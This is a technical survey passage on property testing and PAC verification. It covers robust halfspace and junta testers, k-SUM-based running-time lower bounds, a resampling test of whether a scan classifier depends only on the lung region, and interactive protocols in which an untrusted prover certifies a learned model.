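For halfspaces and the Gaussian, Chen and colleagues give a robust tester that uses on the order of n^(2/3) queries, or about 460 for n = 10,000. It measures the distance from an input to the supposed boundary in two ways. The first uses a rough estimate of the boundary's direction. The second adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and records how often the label stays the same. For a halfspace, if the label stays the same 84% of the time, the input is one unit from the boundary. The two measurements agree everywhere if f is a halfspace. If f is far from every halfspace, they disagree on average over the actual distribution, as long as that distribution passes some simple checks.

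To decide when to abstain, the tester runs this procedure on the real inputs and again on Gaussian inputs that it generates. It abstains if the results differ. A true halfspace passes on the Gaussian inputs, so if it fails on the real ones, the tester abstains instead of wrongly rejecting it. A function far from every halfspace on the real inputs fails there, so the tester doesn't accept it. If the real inputs are Gaussian, the two runs give the same result and the tester accepts or rejects.

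The figure of 460 reflects only how the bound grows with n. The bound also contains a factor of 1/ε³⁸, which the paper does not optimize, so the tester is far from practical. The definition also allows a tester designed for the Gaussian to abstain on every real dataset, because no real dataset is exactly Gaussian.

Without queries, the robust tester needs at least on the order of n^(2/3) examples, compared with √n for one that assumes a Gaussian distribution. The proof shows that the √n tester depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose the distribution is Gaussian but slightly stretched in one unknown direction, and a halfspace's boundary is at right angles to that direction. The stretch makes the halfspace's centre longer, but adding label errors near the boundary can shorten it to the length expected for a perfect halfspace under the standard Gaussian. The √n tester then accepts a function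 that is far from every halfspace. Detecting the stretch directly takes on the order of n examples. The n^(2/3) lower bound applies to any tester that handles such distributions, even one that knows the distribution is Gaussian and the stretch is small.

GPT-6 Astra proposed stronger bounds when the team gave it a nearly final draft, and the paper lists them as conjectures. One is that robust testing without queries needs on the order of n examples, which would remove the advantage over learning. Another is that on the order of log n queries are enough if the tester can choose each query after seeing the earlier answers.

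For some classes, making the tester robust requires almost no extra examples. In *Testable Testing*, Chen and colleagues show that a robust tester for conjunctions needs only on the order of log n random examples, as does a tester that assumes a uniform distribution. The robust tester may abstain if long conjunctions are true more often than they would be under that distribution.

Monotonicity is much harder to test. If the distribution is uniform over n binary attributes, about √n queries are enough, but if it is unknown, the number of queries needed grows as 2 to a power proportional to n. Chen and colleagues prove that a robust tester still needs at least 2 to a power proportional to n^(1/4) queries if it must choose them all in advance. Ignoring constants, this is only about 1,000 queries for n = 10,000, compared with 100 for the uniform tester, but for n = 100 million it is about 10^30,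 compared with 10,000. The proof puts the violations of monotonicity in a few small regions that are likely under the real distribution but that a uniform search would almost never find. Nobody yet knows whether a tester that chooses its queries one at a time can avoid needing exponentially many.

### Few examples, long computation

These bounds count examples and queries. A tester may need few of either but still take a very long time to run. Ferreira Pinto and colleagues prove this without relying on any unproven assumption. For almost any choice of a number of queries and a larger running time, they construct a property whose tester needs about that many queries and at least that much time. For example, a tester can check one property of N-bit strings with about √N queries, but only by taking more than N¹⁰ steps.

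Part of the construction starts with short strings from a set whose membership takes a long time to decide. An error-correcting code turns each short string into a longer one, so that the encodings of any two different strings differ in many places. Without the code, a string outside the set might differ from a member in only one bit, and a tester would be allowed to accept it. The full input repeats the encoded string many times. A tester can recover the short string by reading a small part of the input, but it must then decide whether the string belongs to the set.

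Such properties are artificial, but a similar gap seems to exist for halfspaces when the data contain errors. Testing whether a halfspace labels the data perfectly is fast, because linear programming can find one if it exists. Real data rarely fit perfectly, so a researcher is more likely to ask how far the labels are from the nearest halfspace. About n/ε² examples are enough to estimate this distance to within ε, but the fastest known algorithm takes about 1/εⁿ steps. With five measurements per example (n = 5) and ε = 0.01, this is roughly 50,000 examples and 10 billion steps. If n is not fixed, the problem is NP-hard.

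Ferreira Pinto and colleagues used the k-SUM conjecture to show that some of this gap is unavoidable. The k-SUM problem is to decide whether any k numbers in a list of N add up to zero, and the conjecture is that no algorithm can do this in substantially fewer than N^⌈k/2⌉ steps. They encode a k-SUM problem with k = n + 1 as a set of labelled points, so that a good enough estimate of the distance to the nearest halfspace reveals the answer. If the conjecture is true, the estimate takes about (1/ε)^⌈(n + 1)/2⌉ steps. In their example, n = 4, so the estimate takes about 1/ε³ steps, compared with 1/ε² examples.

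Part of the conjecture has since been refuted. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) refuted it for k = 3 with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. The following month, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, gave faster algorithms for every odd k. As Fischer (2026) points out for 3SUM in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, the old reductions are still correct but no longer provide evidence that a problem is hard. The example with four measurements relies on k = 5, so the conjecture no longer supports it. With five measurements, k is 6. The conjecture still stands for that case, and the predicted gap is again 1/ε³ steps compared with 1/ε² examples.

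Knowing that the inputs are Gaussian may not close the gap. Ferreira Pinto and colleagues also consider algorithms that use only approximate averages over the data, as many learning algorithms effectively do. They prove, without assuming the k-SUM conjecture, that the work these algorithms need to estimate the distance still grows as 1/ε to a power proportional to n. A much faster method would have to use information from individual examples that such averages don't capture.

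## Testing whether a function depends on only a few inputs

Knowing that a classifier is a halfspace doesn't tell an auditor which inputs it uses. A more direct question is whether a function depends on only a few inputs and, if so, which ones. Theorists call a function that depends on at most k of its n inputs a *k-junta*. For example, if the inputs are 100 yes/no entries in a patient's medical record, any rule that uses only ten of them is a 10-junta, however complicated the rule is.

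In *Feature Selection and Junta Testing are Statistically Equivalent*, Beretta, Harms and Koch (2025) study two problems about an unknown target function. The first is to test whether the function is a k-junta, meaning that it depends on at most k of its inputs. In the second, *feature selection*, the function is known to be a k-junta, and the algorithm must name k inputs from which some rule can predict the label with error below ε. In both problems, the algorithm sees only random examples from an unknown distribution.

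Beretta and colleagues prove that the two problems need the same number of examples, up to a constant factor:

(1/ε) × (√(2ᵏ log C(n,k)) + log C(n,k))

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from n. Learning the function takes on the order of (2ᵏ + log C(n,k))/ε examples, because a learner must also find the right output for nearly all of the 2ᵏ combinations of the k inputs' values. With 100 inputs there are about 17 trillion sets of ten, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 44. The table gives the figures for ε = 0.05, ignoring constant factors. The last row is for testers that can choose their inputs.

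| | n = 100, k = 10 | n = 10,000, k = 10 | n = 100, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing or selecting, random examples | 5,100 | 9,000 | 171,000 |
| Learning the function, random examples | 21,400 | 22,700 | 21 million |
| Testing, queries | 230 | 230 | 490 |

Testing needs less than twice as many examples when the number of irrelevant inputs is multiplied by 100, but more than 30 times as many when ten relevant inputs are added.

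Blais and colleagues showed that testing juntas takes far fewer examples than learning them. The 2025 result shows that all of this saving comes from not learning the function's outputs, because a tester that only answers yes or no needs as many examples as an algorithm that also identifies the relevant inputs. The usual method of learning a function and then comparing it with fresh examples doesn't establish this, since feature selection produces a list of inputs, not a function.

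### Ruling out sets of inputs

The same brute-force algorithm solves both problems with the optimal number of examples:

1. Draw the random examples.
2. For each set T of k inputs, look for two examples that agree on every input in T but have different labels. Such a pair proves that the function does not depend on T alone.
3. If some set has no such pair, accept, or output that set. If every set has one, reject.

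The algorithm never rejects a k-junta, because the set of inputs the junta uses never produces a contradictory pair. The number of examples it needs therefore depends on how long it takes to rule out the wrong sets.

Ten inputs can take 1,024 combinations of values. A wrong set of ten is hard to rule out if 90% of patients share a single combination and the same label, while the other 10% are spread evenly across the remaining 1,023 combinations and half the patients in each are ill. The best rule based on these inputs is then wrong for 5% of patients. Among 5,100 examples, about 510 have one of the rarer combinations. They form about 130,000 pairs, of which about 127 share a combination and about 63 contradict each other by also having opposite labels. The probability that no contradictory pair appears is below one in 10²². Even if all 17 trillion sets were this hard to rule out, the probability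 that any of them would produce no contradictory pair is about one in a billion.

In this kind of case, m examples give about m²ε²/2ᵏ contradictory pairs. Ruling out every wrong set takes on the order of log C(n,k) such pairs, and solving for m gives the main term of the formula. A researcher who names the ten inputs in advance has only one set to rule out, so one expected contradictory pair is roughly enough. That takes about 640 examples instead of 5,100.

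To prove that no method needs fewer examples, Beretta and colleagues show that a random junta is hard to distinguish from a completely random function. They build the junta by choosing k inputs at random, then labeling a random half of the 2ᵏ combinations of their values positive and the other half negative. As long as no two examples agree on all the chosen inputs, the labels look like coin tosses, just as they do for a completely random function. But a completely random function is almost certainly far from every k-junta, so a tester must reject it and accept the junta. This argument alone shows that a tester needs about √(2ᵏ) examples, by the same birthday calculation as before.

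The logarithm appears because the tester isn't told which inputs to compare. Two examples that agree on the junta's ten inputs may also agree on many other sets of ten. The proof counts how many juntas produce each possible labelling of the sample and shows that the counts are nearly equal, so the labels still look random. This requires two random juntas to label the whole sample identically about as rarely as two lists of coin tosses would match. Juntas that share many inputs match more often, but two random sets of ten inputs out of 100 have only one input in common on average. For feature selection, the proof places the junta's inputs in one of two halves of the full set. If the labels look random either way, the algorithm has no basis for choosing between the halves.

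When ε is a constant, this lower bound holds even if the tester knows that the distribution is uniform. For halfspaces, by contrast, testing takes √n examples instead of n when the distribution is a known Gaussian.

Knowing that the inputs are uniformly distributed may save computing time. The brute-force algorithm is slow because it may have to examine all 17 trillion sets. For every two examples with opposite labels, the chosen set must contain an input on which they differ, which makes the search a version of *set cover*, a well-known hard problem. Beretta and colleagues derive a lower bound on running time from the strong exponential time hypothesis, which says roughly that no algorithm for deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied is much faster than trying every possible assignment. If the hypothesis is true, no distribution-free tester that relies on random examples can run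 in time n^(k − γ) for any constant γ > 0, even for ε = 1/3. Under the uniform distribution, a known algorithm learns k-juntas in about n^(0.6k) steps. With n = 100 and k = 10, that is 10¹² steps, whereas nᵏ is 10²⁰.

### Testing with chosen inputs

Queries reduce the amount of data needed much further. In *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally*, Blais gave a tester that makes on the order of k log k + k/ε queries under the uniform distribution, for any n. For constant ε, the first term dominates when k is large. When k = 10 and ε = 0.05, the first term is about 33 and the second is 200. Tal and Yuan (2026) state in *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing* that the bound is optimal for constant ε.

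The survey *Testing Juntas* describes an earlier method that randomly divides the n inputs into about k² groups, so that the relevant inputs mostly land in different groups. For each group, the method gives the inputs in that group new random values many times and checks whether the output changes. It accepts if at most k groups ever changed the output. This takes about k⁴/ε queries, ignoring logarithmic factors.

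Faster testers find the relevant groups by binary search. The tester looks for a pair of points that agree on all the relevant groups it has already found but give different outputs, which means another group must be relevant. It changes half of the remaining groups from the first point's values to the second's and runs the function again. The output shows which half contains a relevant group. With 100 groups, about seven such steps find one. The tester rejects once it has found k + 1 relevant groups, and accepts if it repeatedly fails to find such a pair. It never rejects a k-junta, because k relevant inputs cannot lie in more than k groups.

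This approach also works when the distribution is unknown. *Almost Optimal Testers for Concise Representations* (Bshouty, 2019) gives a distribution-free tester for juntas that runs in polynomial time and makes k/ε queries, up to logarithmic factors. A distribution-free tester for halfspaces, by contrast, needs nearly n queries. However, the junta tester must be able to choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. *Distribution-free Junta Testing* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) proves that a distribution-free tester that chooses all its queries in advance needs at least on the order of 2^(k/3) queries, or about a million for k = 60.

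Testing also takes fewer queries than feature selection, because a tester can count the relevant groups without finding out which input in each group matters. Each query to a yes/no function reveals at most one bit, so identifying one set among 17 trillion takes at least 44 queries. For n = 10,000 it takes at least 111, and this minimum grows with n, while the number of queries needed for testing does not.

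### Checking a model against a named set

The makers of a scan classifier usually know which inputs they want it to use, so a checker doesn't have to search for them. Let S be the pixels of the lung region. A *resampling test* checks whether the model depends only on S:

1. Run the model on a real scan.
2. Keep the pixels in S, replace everything else with new content, and run the model again. The choice of new content must not depend on the content it replaces, except through S.
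3. Repeat with fresh scans and count how often the answer changes.

If the model depends only on S, its answer never changes when the rest of the image is replaced. Suppose instead that the model is ε-far from every function of S, meaning that it disagrees with each one on more than a fraction ε of scans. If a fixed rule fills in the rest of the image, S determines the whole altered image, so the model's answer on the altered image is a function of S. The model's answers on the original and altered images therefore differ with probability greater than ε. If the new content is random, the same argument applies to each outcome of the random choices, and therefore on average.

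Since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%, 299 unchanged pairs are enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, that the model is 0.01-far from depending only on S. The test takes 598 runs of the model and no diagnoses, regardless of the size of the image or of S.

The brute-force algorithm needs two patients who happen to agree on every input in S. With ten yes/no inputs and ε = 0.05, that took about 640 examples. With half a million pixels, such a pair would practically never turn up. The resampling test creates the second patient, so at ε = 0.05 it needs only 59 pairs, however many inputs S contains.

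The guarantee for unchanged pairs holds for any filler, including plain grey, but a changed answer is harder to interpret. A model might use only the lung on every real scan and still change its answer when most of the image is grey, because it was not trained on such images. To measure how much the model relies on the surroundings in real scans, the checker needs to draw replacement surroundings from their distribution among real scans with the same lung region.

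With such a filler, the rate of change is also at most twice the model's distance from the nearest function of S. Consider all scans with a particular lung region, and let p be the fraction that the model labels 1. The best function of S gives the more common answer and errs on a fraction min(p, 1 − p) of these scans. Two independent versions of the scan receive different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), which is between one and two times this error. For p = 0.9, the error is 10% and the answers differ 18% of the time. Tal and Yuan give a similar inequality for uniform inputs. If the model's answer changes in 30 of 3,000 pairs, a rate of 1%, its distance from the nearest function of S is probably about 0.5% to 1%.

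Sampling realistic surroundings for a given lung may require a generative model of scans, and errors in that model affect the result. The generator also must not take the original surroundings as input, since it might then reproduce the scanner's mark.

In the earlier example, the mark agrees with the state of the lung on 99.5% of scans, so even a perfect generator will nearly always add the same mark again. A model that uses the mark alone will then change its answer on only about 1% of pairs. The checker can instead take the surroundings from another patient chosen at random, which breaks the correlation. If half of all scans have the mark, the same model changes its answer on half of the pairs, and ten pairs are enough to detect it with probability above 99.9%.

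Swapping surroundings may produce combinations that no real patient has, so a change in the model's output does not prove that the model uses the surroundings on real scans. But if all 299 pairs agree, the checker can be 95% confident that the model is within 1% of some function of S on real scans, and equally confident that this is true on the swapped ones.

The test requires the intended feature to be specified as a set S of raw inputs, such as the pixels that show the lung. A model that detects a drainage tube across the lung, rather than the disease, passes because the tube's pixels are also in S. A model that gives every scan the same answer also passes. No choice of S separates the shape of a tumour from the overall brightness of the lung, because both involve the same pixels. To test whether a model relies on a concept inside the network, a checker would need a way to hold that concept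 fixed while changing everything else.

The test can also miss rare dependence. If the surroundings change the answer on only 0.1% of pairs, a test of 299 pairs finds no change about 74% of the time. Ruling out 0.001-far models with 95% confidence takes 2,995 pairs, which is still little compute. The test needs a lot of compute only when the dependence is so rare that even millions of runs may not reveal it.

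### Small dependence on many inputs

A trained network rarely ignores an input completely. A checker with a named set of inputs can allow for this by limiting how often the output changes instead of requiring that it never change. An auditor without such a list may want to know whether some ten inputs explain nearly all of a model's behaviour. The binary-search tester would probably reject a model that gives a tiny weight to every input, because it counts a group of inputs as relevant however rarely the group changes the output. Nadimpalli and Patel (2024), in *Optimal Non-Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing via Local Estimators*, point out that a few variables often explain most but not all of a function, and that one would still like to treat such a function as a junta.

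A tolerant tester must accept functions that are ε₁-close to some k-junta and reject those that are ε₂-far from every k-junta. *Tolerant Junta Testing and the Connection to Submodular Optimization and Function Isomorphism* (2016) gives a tester that accepts functions within about ε/k of a k-junta and rejects those ε-far from every k-junta, using k²/ε queries up to logarithmic factors. To accept functions at distances up to a constant fraction of ε, the same method needs a number of queries exponential in k.

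Later methods need fewer queries under the uniform distribution. When ε₁ and ε₂ are constants, the tester of Nadimpalli and Patel (2024) uses about 2^√k queries, and they prove that no tester that chooses all its queries in advance can do much better. Chen, Patel and Servedio (2025), in *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions*, reduced the number to about 2^(k^(1/3)) by choosing later queries based on earlier answers. Both exponents omit logarithmic factors. For k = 1,000,000, testing without tolerance takes about 20 million queries, compared with about 2¹⁰⁰ for the 2025 method and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for the 2024 method.

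It is not known whether tolerant testing needs this many queries. *New Lower Bounds for Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing* (2023) proved the first lower bound that grows faster than any polynomial in k, but only when the gap between ε₁ and ε₂ shrinks as k grows. Tal and Yuan note that even for a gap as wide as ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.49, nobody has found a tester that needs substantially fewer than 2^(k^(1/3)) queries or proved that a polynomial number is too few.

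The paper's lower bound, for functions that are only weakly related to any junta, helps explain why an unknown set is harder to test than a named one. The proof chooses k inputs at random and keeps them hidden. For each combination of values of these inputs, it tosses one coin and assigns the result to a large collection of points that share that combination but differ widely from each other on the remaining inputs. Every other point gets its own coin toss. The function therefore agrees with some function of the hidden inputs more often than a random function would. A tester that changes a few inputs at a time gets only independent coin tosses. To detect the pattern, it would have to keep all the hidden inputs fixed while changing many of the others, and there are too many possible sets to try. A checker that is given a set S doesn't need to search, because every pair in the resampling test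 keeps the inputs in S fixed and resamples the others.

Tal and Yuan also show that a quantum computer could distinguish these functions from random ones with a number of queries polynomial in k, though the known method takes exponential time.

When the distribution is unknown, tolerant testing is hard even with unlimited queries. *A strong composition theorem for junta complexity* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2023) proves that it is NP-hard to distinguish functions that are 1/4-close to some k-junta from functions that are 1/3-far from every k-junta. The problem remains NP-hard even if the functions to be accepted match a k-junta on every input the distribution can produce. Bshouty's fast tester avoids this difficulty only because it may reject a function that differs from the junta on inputs that never occur. A trained model could easily be such a function, since its training data barely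 constrain what it does with images unlike any real scan.

The proof starts from an older result that the problem is NP-hard when ε is very small. Blanc and colleagues then build a new function that outputs 1 when an odd number of many independent copies of the original function equal 1. If a junta matches each copy perfectly, combining those juntas matches the new function perfectly. If the best junta errs on 1% of inputs for each of 100 copies, combining those juntas gives an error of about 43%. The main difficulty is proving that no other junta of similar total size does much better on the new function. Given that proof, a fast tester for large distances would also solve the NP-hard small-distance problem.

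## Checking a learner's result with the learner's help

A checker who is told which inputs a function supposedly uses can test that claim with far less work than one who has to find the inputs. The company that trained a model can often supply such information, and it usually has much more data than the buyer. But it wants to sell the model, so the buyer can't simply trust what it says. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted *prover* exchanges messages with a weaker *verifier* and tries to convince it that a claim is true. PAC verification, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced, applies this idea to the near-best claim, that no function in a class C has a loss more than ε below the model's.

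### What the protocol must guarantee

The prover and the verifier each have their own access to the same unknown distribution. For example, the prover may be able to make queries while the verifier sees only random examples. After they exchange messages, the verifier either outputs a hypothesis h or rejects. A protocol must meet three conditions:

- *Completeness:* if the prover follows the protocol, then with probability at least 1 − δ the verifier outputs an h with L(h) ≤ L(C) + ε.
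- *Soundness:* whatever the prover does, the verifier outputs an h that violates this inequality with probability at most δ.
- *Efficiency:* the verifier and the honest prover both need only polynomial amounts of data and computing time.

Soundness must hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power, so it can't rest on a cryptographic assumption. It protects the verifier from accepting a bad model but doesn't guarantee a good one, because a dishonest prover can always make the verifier reject. Some protocols guarantee only L(h) ≤ 2L(C) + ε, so the loss of the model h may be up to twice the lowest loss in the class C, plus ε.

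A proof that the company ran its training program correctly would not meet these conditions. Protocols for such proofs assume that both sides know the input, but here the relevant input is the whole population of patients, which the verifier can only sample. PAC verification doesn't check how the company found h, so a lucky guess passes if it is good enough. For the same reason, it doesn't show which features a model uses.

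### Why a claimed answer helps

Suppose a study reports the average levels of 10,000 proteins in patients with some disease, and a second team wants to check the list. Assume the levels follow independent bell curves with variance 1. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a result by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart that estimating n such averages to within a total distance of ε takes on the order of n/ε² patients, while checking a reported list takes on the order of √n/ε². For ε = 0.5, that means on the order of 40,000 patients to estimate the averages and 400 to check them.

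To check the list, the team subtracts the reported averages from its own patients' levels. If the report is correct, the true averages of the differences are all zero. The team therefore only has to estimate one number, the squared length of the list of average differences. It can do this from pairs of patients, as halfspace testers do with the centre. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that such savings could make some scientific studies cheaper to replicate.

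To show that a function is nearly the best in its class, the prover has to give evidence that every other function in the class does badly too. Goldwasser and colleagues call this evidence a *certificate of loss*.

### A certificate for one cutoff

A blood test might label patients ill if their reading is at or above some cutoff. The class contains one function for each possible cutoff. To prove that no cutoff works well, the prover names two readings, a and b, with a no higher than b. These readings define two groups, the ill patients with readings below a and the healthy patients with readings of b or more.

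A cutoff at or above *a* labels everyone in the ill group healthy. A cutoff below *a* is also below *b*, so it labels everyone in the healthy group ill. So if each group contains 10% of all patients, every cutoff is wrong about at least 10% of patients. The verifier can use a thousand patients to estimate each group's share to within about two percentage points.

A certificate for at least half of the lowest possible loss always exists. Suppose the best cutoff misclassifies 20% of all patients, made up of 15% who are ill with readings below it and 5% who are healthy with readings above it. The prover moves a down from the cutoff until only 10% of all patients are ill with readings below a. Ill patients with readings between a and the cutoff then make up 5% of the total, and there must be at least as many healthy patients in that range, because otherwise lowering the cutoff to a would have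 reduced the error. The prover can therefore move b down until healthy patients with readings above b also make up 10% of the total.

Such a certificate can sometimes prove only half of the lowest possible loss. Suppose the correct rule is a cutoff with half the patients on each side, but 10% of the labels are wrong at every reading. The lowest possible loss is 10%, but no choice of a and b makes both groups larger than 5%. The verifier must therefore accept models with losses up to about twice the certified value, so it can give only the weaker guarantee with the factor of two.

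### Ten thousand certificates at once

For one cutoff, the certificate doesn't reduce the number of examples the verifier needs, because the verifier could find a good cutoff from about as many. The certificate helps when there are many cutoffs. Suppose 10,000 clinics of equal size calibrate their machines differently, so each needs its own cutoff. The class of all such lists of d cutoffs has VC dimension d. The company sends its list and a separate certificate for each clinic.

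If each clinic's certificate lists two groups that each contain 10% of its patients, each group makes up only 0.001% of the whole population. Measuring all 20,000 groups separately would take far too many patients. Goldwasser and colleagues treat the groups, plus a category for everyone else, as the possible outcomes of a single distribution. The certificates give the expected probability of each outcome, and the verifier checks the whole distribution at once using *identity testing*. The number of samples this requires is roughly proportional to the square root of the number of outcomes.

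The verifier could draw 5,000 patients, of whom about 1,000 should fall into one of the groups. If the certificates are correct, about 25 pairs of these patients will share a group. Suppose instead that each clinic has only one of its two claimed groups, and that this group is twice as large as claimed. If everyone else in the clinic has the same label as that group, a cutoff could make no errors. About 1,000 of the sampled patients still fall into a listed group, so the verifier can't detect the false certificates from this count. But these patients are spread over 10,000 groups instead of 20,000, so about 50 pairs share a group, rather than 25. The same sample would be useless for setting the cutoffs of about 6,000 clinics, because it includes no patients from them.

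The verifier can also handle certificates that list unequal probabilities by dividing the more likely outcomes into smaller pieces of roughly equal probability and testing those. The table shows how the resources needed grow with d for a fixed ε, ignoring constants and, in the last two rows, logarithmic factors.

| Task | Examples | For d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the cutoffs | d | 10,000 |
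| Estimating the lowest possible loss without a prover | at least d/log d | 1,100 |
| Checking the certificates | √d | 100 |
| Preparing the certificates | d³ | 10¹² |

The figure for estimating the lowest loss without a prover comes from the support-size problem, as does the lower bound for halfspaces. Goldwasser and colleagues put healthy patients with high readings in every clinic, and ill patients with low readings only in the clinics that belong to an unknown distribution's support. Every cutoff makes errors in a clinic with both kinds of patient, while a cutoff can be perfect in a clinic with only healthy ones, so the lowest total loss is proportional to the size of the support. The same lower bound applies to learning with the factor of two, so the saving comes from the prover's help rather than from the weaker guarantee.

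The last row of the table shows a serious drawback, which is that an honest company needs far more data to prepare its certificates than to find the cutoffs, because the identity test reliably accepts only claims that are correct to within a small multiple of 1/√d. But because the company sends only one message, any number of buyers can check the same certificates with their own patients. The resources the verifier needs also grow as 1/ε⁶ in this protocol, although Goldwasser and colleagues believe that 1/ε² is achievable.

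### Removing the factor of two

*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2023) gives a protocol without the factor of two. It works for lists of cutoffs and for the larger class of functions that are positive on at most d intervals of a line. The prover sends a coarse summary of the data instead of certifying that other functions do badly. To make the summary, the prover divides the line into about 12d/ε cells of equal probability and reports the share of positive labels in each. The verifier checks the summary with an identity test, then searches it for the best function.

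The coarse summary is accurate enough because a function with d intervals has only 2d endpoints. Within a cell that contains no endpoint, the function gives every input the same label, so the summary determines its error there. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, there are 12,000 cells, and at most 200 of them contain endpoints and together hold less than 2% of the distribution. Up to logarithmic factors, the verifier needs about √d/ε^2.5 examples, and the honest prover needs about d²/ε⁴ instead of d³/ε⁴.

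In 2026, Bun and colleagues extended verification to unions of separate rectangles in several dimensions. Their method tests whether a limited class of functions is enough to distinguish a distribution from a reference.

Mutreja and Shafer also proved a lower bound of √d/ε² examples for verifying any class of VC dimension d. A prover can therefore reduce the dependence on d from linear to √d, but no further.

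The proof takes d points that the class can label in every possible way and compares two cases. In one, the label is a fresh coin toss each time a point appears, so every function has a loss of 50%. In the other, each point has a randomly chosen label that appears slightly more often, so some function in the class has a loss more than ε below 50%. A point that appears only once looks the same in both cases. The verifier has to detect that repeats of the same point have matching labels slightly more than half the time, and collecting enough repeats takes about √d/ε² examples.

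The prover can't help because a tester working alone could simulate it. The tester runs the verifier on the real data and answers its messages as an honest prover would if the labels were coin tosses. This takes no real data, since the tester can toss the coins itself. If the labels really are coin tosses, the verifier must accept some function, whose loss will be 50%. If they aren't, the tester is acting as a dishonest prover, so the verifier must reject or output a function with a loss clearly below 50%. The tester can distinguish these outcomes with a small number of extra examples. A verifier that needed fewer than about √d/ε² examples would therefore let the tester distinguish the two cases with fewer examples than that task requires.

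### A class where verifying costs as much as learning

For some classes, the prover's help saves almost no examples. Goldwasser and colleagues construct one such class on n = 2d² points by randomly selecting *balanced* functions, which label half of the points 1 and the other half 0. They choose the class so that its VC dimension is at most on the order of d log d, which means that learning takes at most about d log d examples for a fixed ε.

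In the difficult case, the correct label of every point is 1, but the verifier doesn't know how likely each point is. Every function in the class labels half of the points 0, so its loss is the total probability of those points.

The proof compares two kinds of distribution. In the first, all n points are equally likely, and every function in the class has a loss of exactly 50%. All are equally good, so the verifier must accept one when the prover is honest. In the second, the distribution is uniform over the points that some function f in the class labels 1. Then f has a loss of zero, and the verifier must not accept a function with a loss above ε.

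For d = 10,000 there are 200 million points. A sample of 2,000 has a 1% chance of containing a repeated point if all the points are possible, and a 2% chance if only half are. Without repeats, the sample gives the verifier almost no way to tell the two cases apart. A dishonest prover can therefore act exactly as an honest one would if all the points were equally likely, and the verifier will accept some function h.

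h might happen to be a good choice for f, but the class contains many functions that label every point in the sample 1, and the data could have come from the 1 half of any of them. Any two functions in the class share at most three quarters of their 1 halves. They would have to share more for h to have a loss below 1/8 on both, so h must be bad for at least one of them, and the verifier can't tell whether that one is f. To avoid this, the verifier needs enough examples to see repeats, which means on the order of √n, or about d.

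This bound holds even if the prover knows the distribution perfectly, because the verifier can't distinguish an honest prover from a dishonest one that pretends the distribution is uniform.

The square-root reduction from identity testing still applies here, but to the number of points, 2d², whose square root is about 1.4d. Mutreja and Shafer give an example that uses *all* the balanced functions on 2n points. An investor must choose n of 2n items before one is drawn at random, and loses if the item drawn is not among them. Choosing well takes on the order of n/ε² samples, while checking advice takes about √n/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Removing most of the functions from such a class greatly reduces the number of samples needed for learning, but may not reduce the number needed for verifying.

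The lower bound applies only to *proper* verification, in which the verifier's output must belong to the class. Without this restriction, the prover could send the function that labels everything 1, and the verifier could confirm its low error with on the order of 1/ε² examples. The same approach works whenever the label is a fixed function of the input that the prover can find and describe briefly. The bound therefore matters to a buyer who insists on a particular kind of model, perhaps because people can inspect it, but not to one who only wants low error. When labels are noisy, nobody knows how many examples improper verification can require. Mutreja and Shafer think some classes probably need nearly d examples even with improper verification.

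### A prover that can make queries

A prover may also have a better kind of access to data than the verifier. For example, a company may be able to run experiments on inputs of its choice, while the verifier sees only random cases. Goldwasser and colleagues give a protocol for this situation. It applies when each input consists of n yes/no attributes drawn uniformly at random, and its label, +1 or −1, is a fixed function f of those attributes.

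The protocol uses *parities*. The parity of a set of attributes is +1 if an even number of them are present and −1 if an odd number are. Every function f on n attributes is a weighted sum of the 2ⁿ parities. A parity's weight is the average of its product with f, so a weight of 0.2 means the two agree on 60% of inputs. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so at most 100 parities can have weights of size 0.1 or more. A function is *Fourier-sparse* if only a few of its weights are nonzero. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, such functions include decision trees and many simple circuits.

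The verifier can estimate the weight of any one parity from random examples, but 100 attributes have about 10³⁰ parities, so finding the ones that matter is difficult. Under a common assumption called *learning parity with noise*, no efficient algorithm can find them from random examples alone. An algorithm that Goldreich and Levin published in 1989 finds them efficiently by using queries. If f were exactly a parity, adding or removing one attribute would reverse its output if and only if that attribute belonged to the parity's set. When f only resembles a parity, the algorithm compares outputs in this way at many inputs and takes a majority vote.

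In the protocol, the verifier runs this algorithm and asks the prover for the outputs. It chooses the inputs so that some are random examples whose labels it already knows, and the prover can't tell which. If any of the prover's answers contradicts a known label, the verifier rejects.

For 100 attributes and weights of at least 0.1, the verifier uses 26 random examples in each round and asks the prover for about 6.7 billion outputs. The request has one batch for each attribute, and the verifier puts all the known examples in one batch, picked at random. To corrupt the majority vote, the prover has to falsify more than 2.5% of the answers in some batch, and the verifier then catches it with probability at least 1/4,000 in each round. After 12,000 rounds, the prover's chance of escaping detection is about 5%.

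At the end, the verifier has a list of candidate parities and estimates their weights from its own random examples. Irrelevant parities on the list do no harm because their estimated weights will be close to zero. The hidden examples are meant to stop the prover from concealing a parity that matters. The resources required grow only polynomially with n, but billions of queries per round are far from practical.

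*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) gives a protocol in which the number of examples the verifier needs doesn't depend on n. The verifier randomly sorts the parities into groups so that two large weights rarely share a group. It then estimates the sum of the fourth powers of each group's weights, without listing the group's members. Small weights add almost nothing to this sum, so the verifier can tell the size of the group's largest weight but not which parity has it. The prover names the parity, and the verifier checks that its weight is as large as expected. If the prover leaves out a parity with a large weight, the verifier notices that the weight is missing.

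Estimating these sums requires queries, which the verifier again sends to the prover. It hides one known example at a random position among Q queries. The verifier catches a prover that falsifies one answer with probability 1/Q, so it repeats the process on the order of Q times and uses about Q² examples in total. This works for any verifier that can choose its queries in advance and whose queries each look like a random input. Gur and colleagues use it in two further protocols, both for the uniform distribution:

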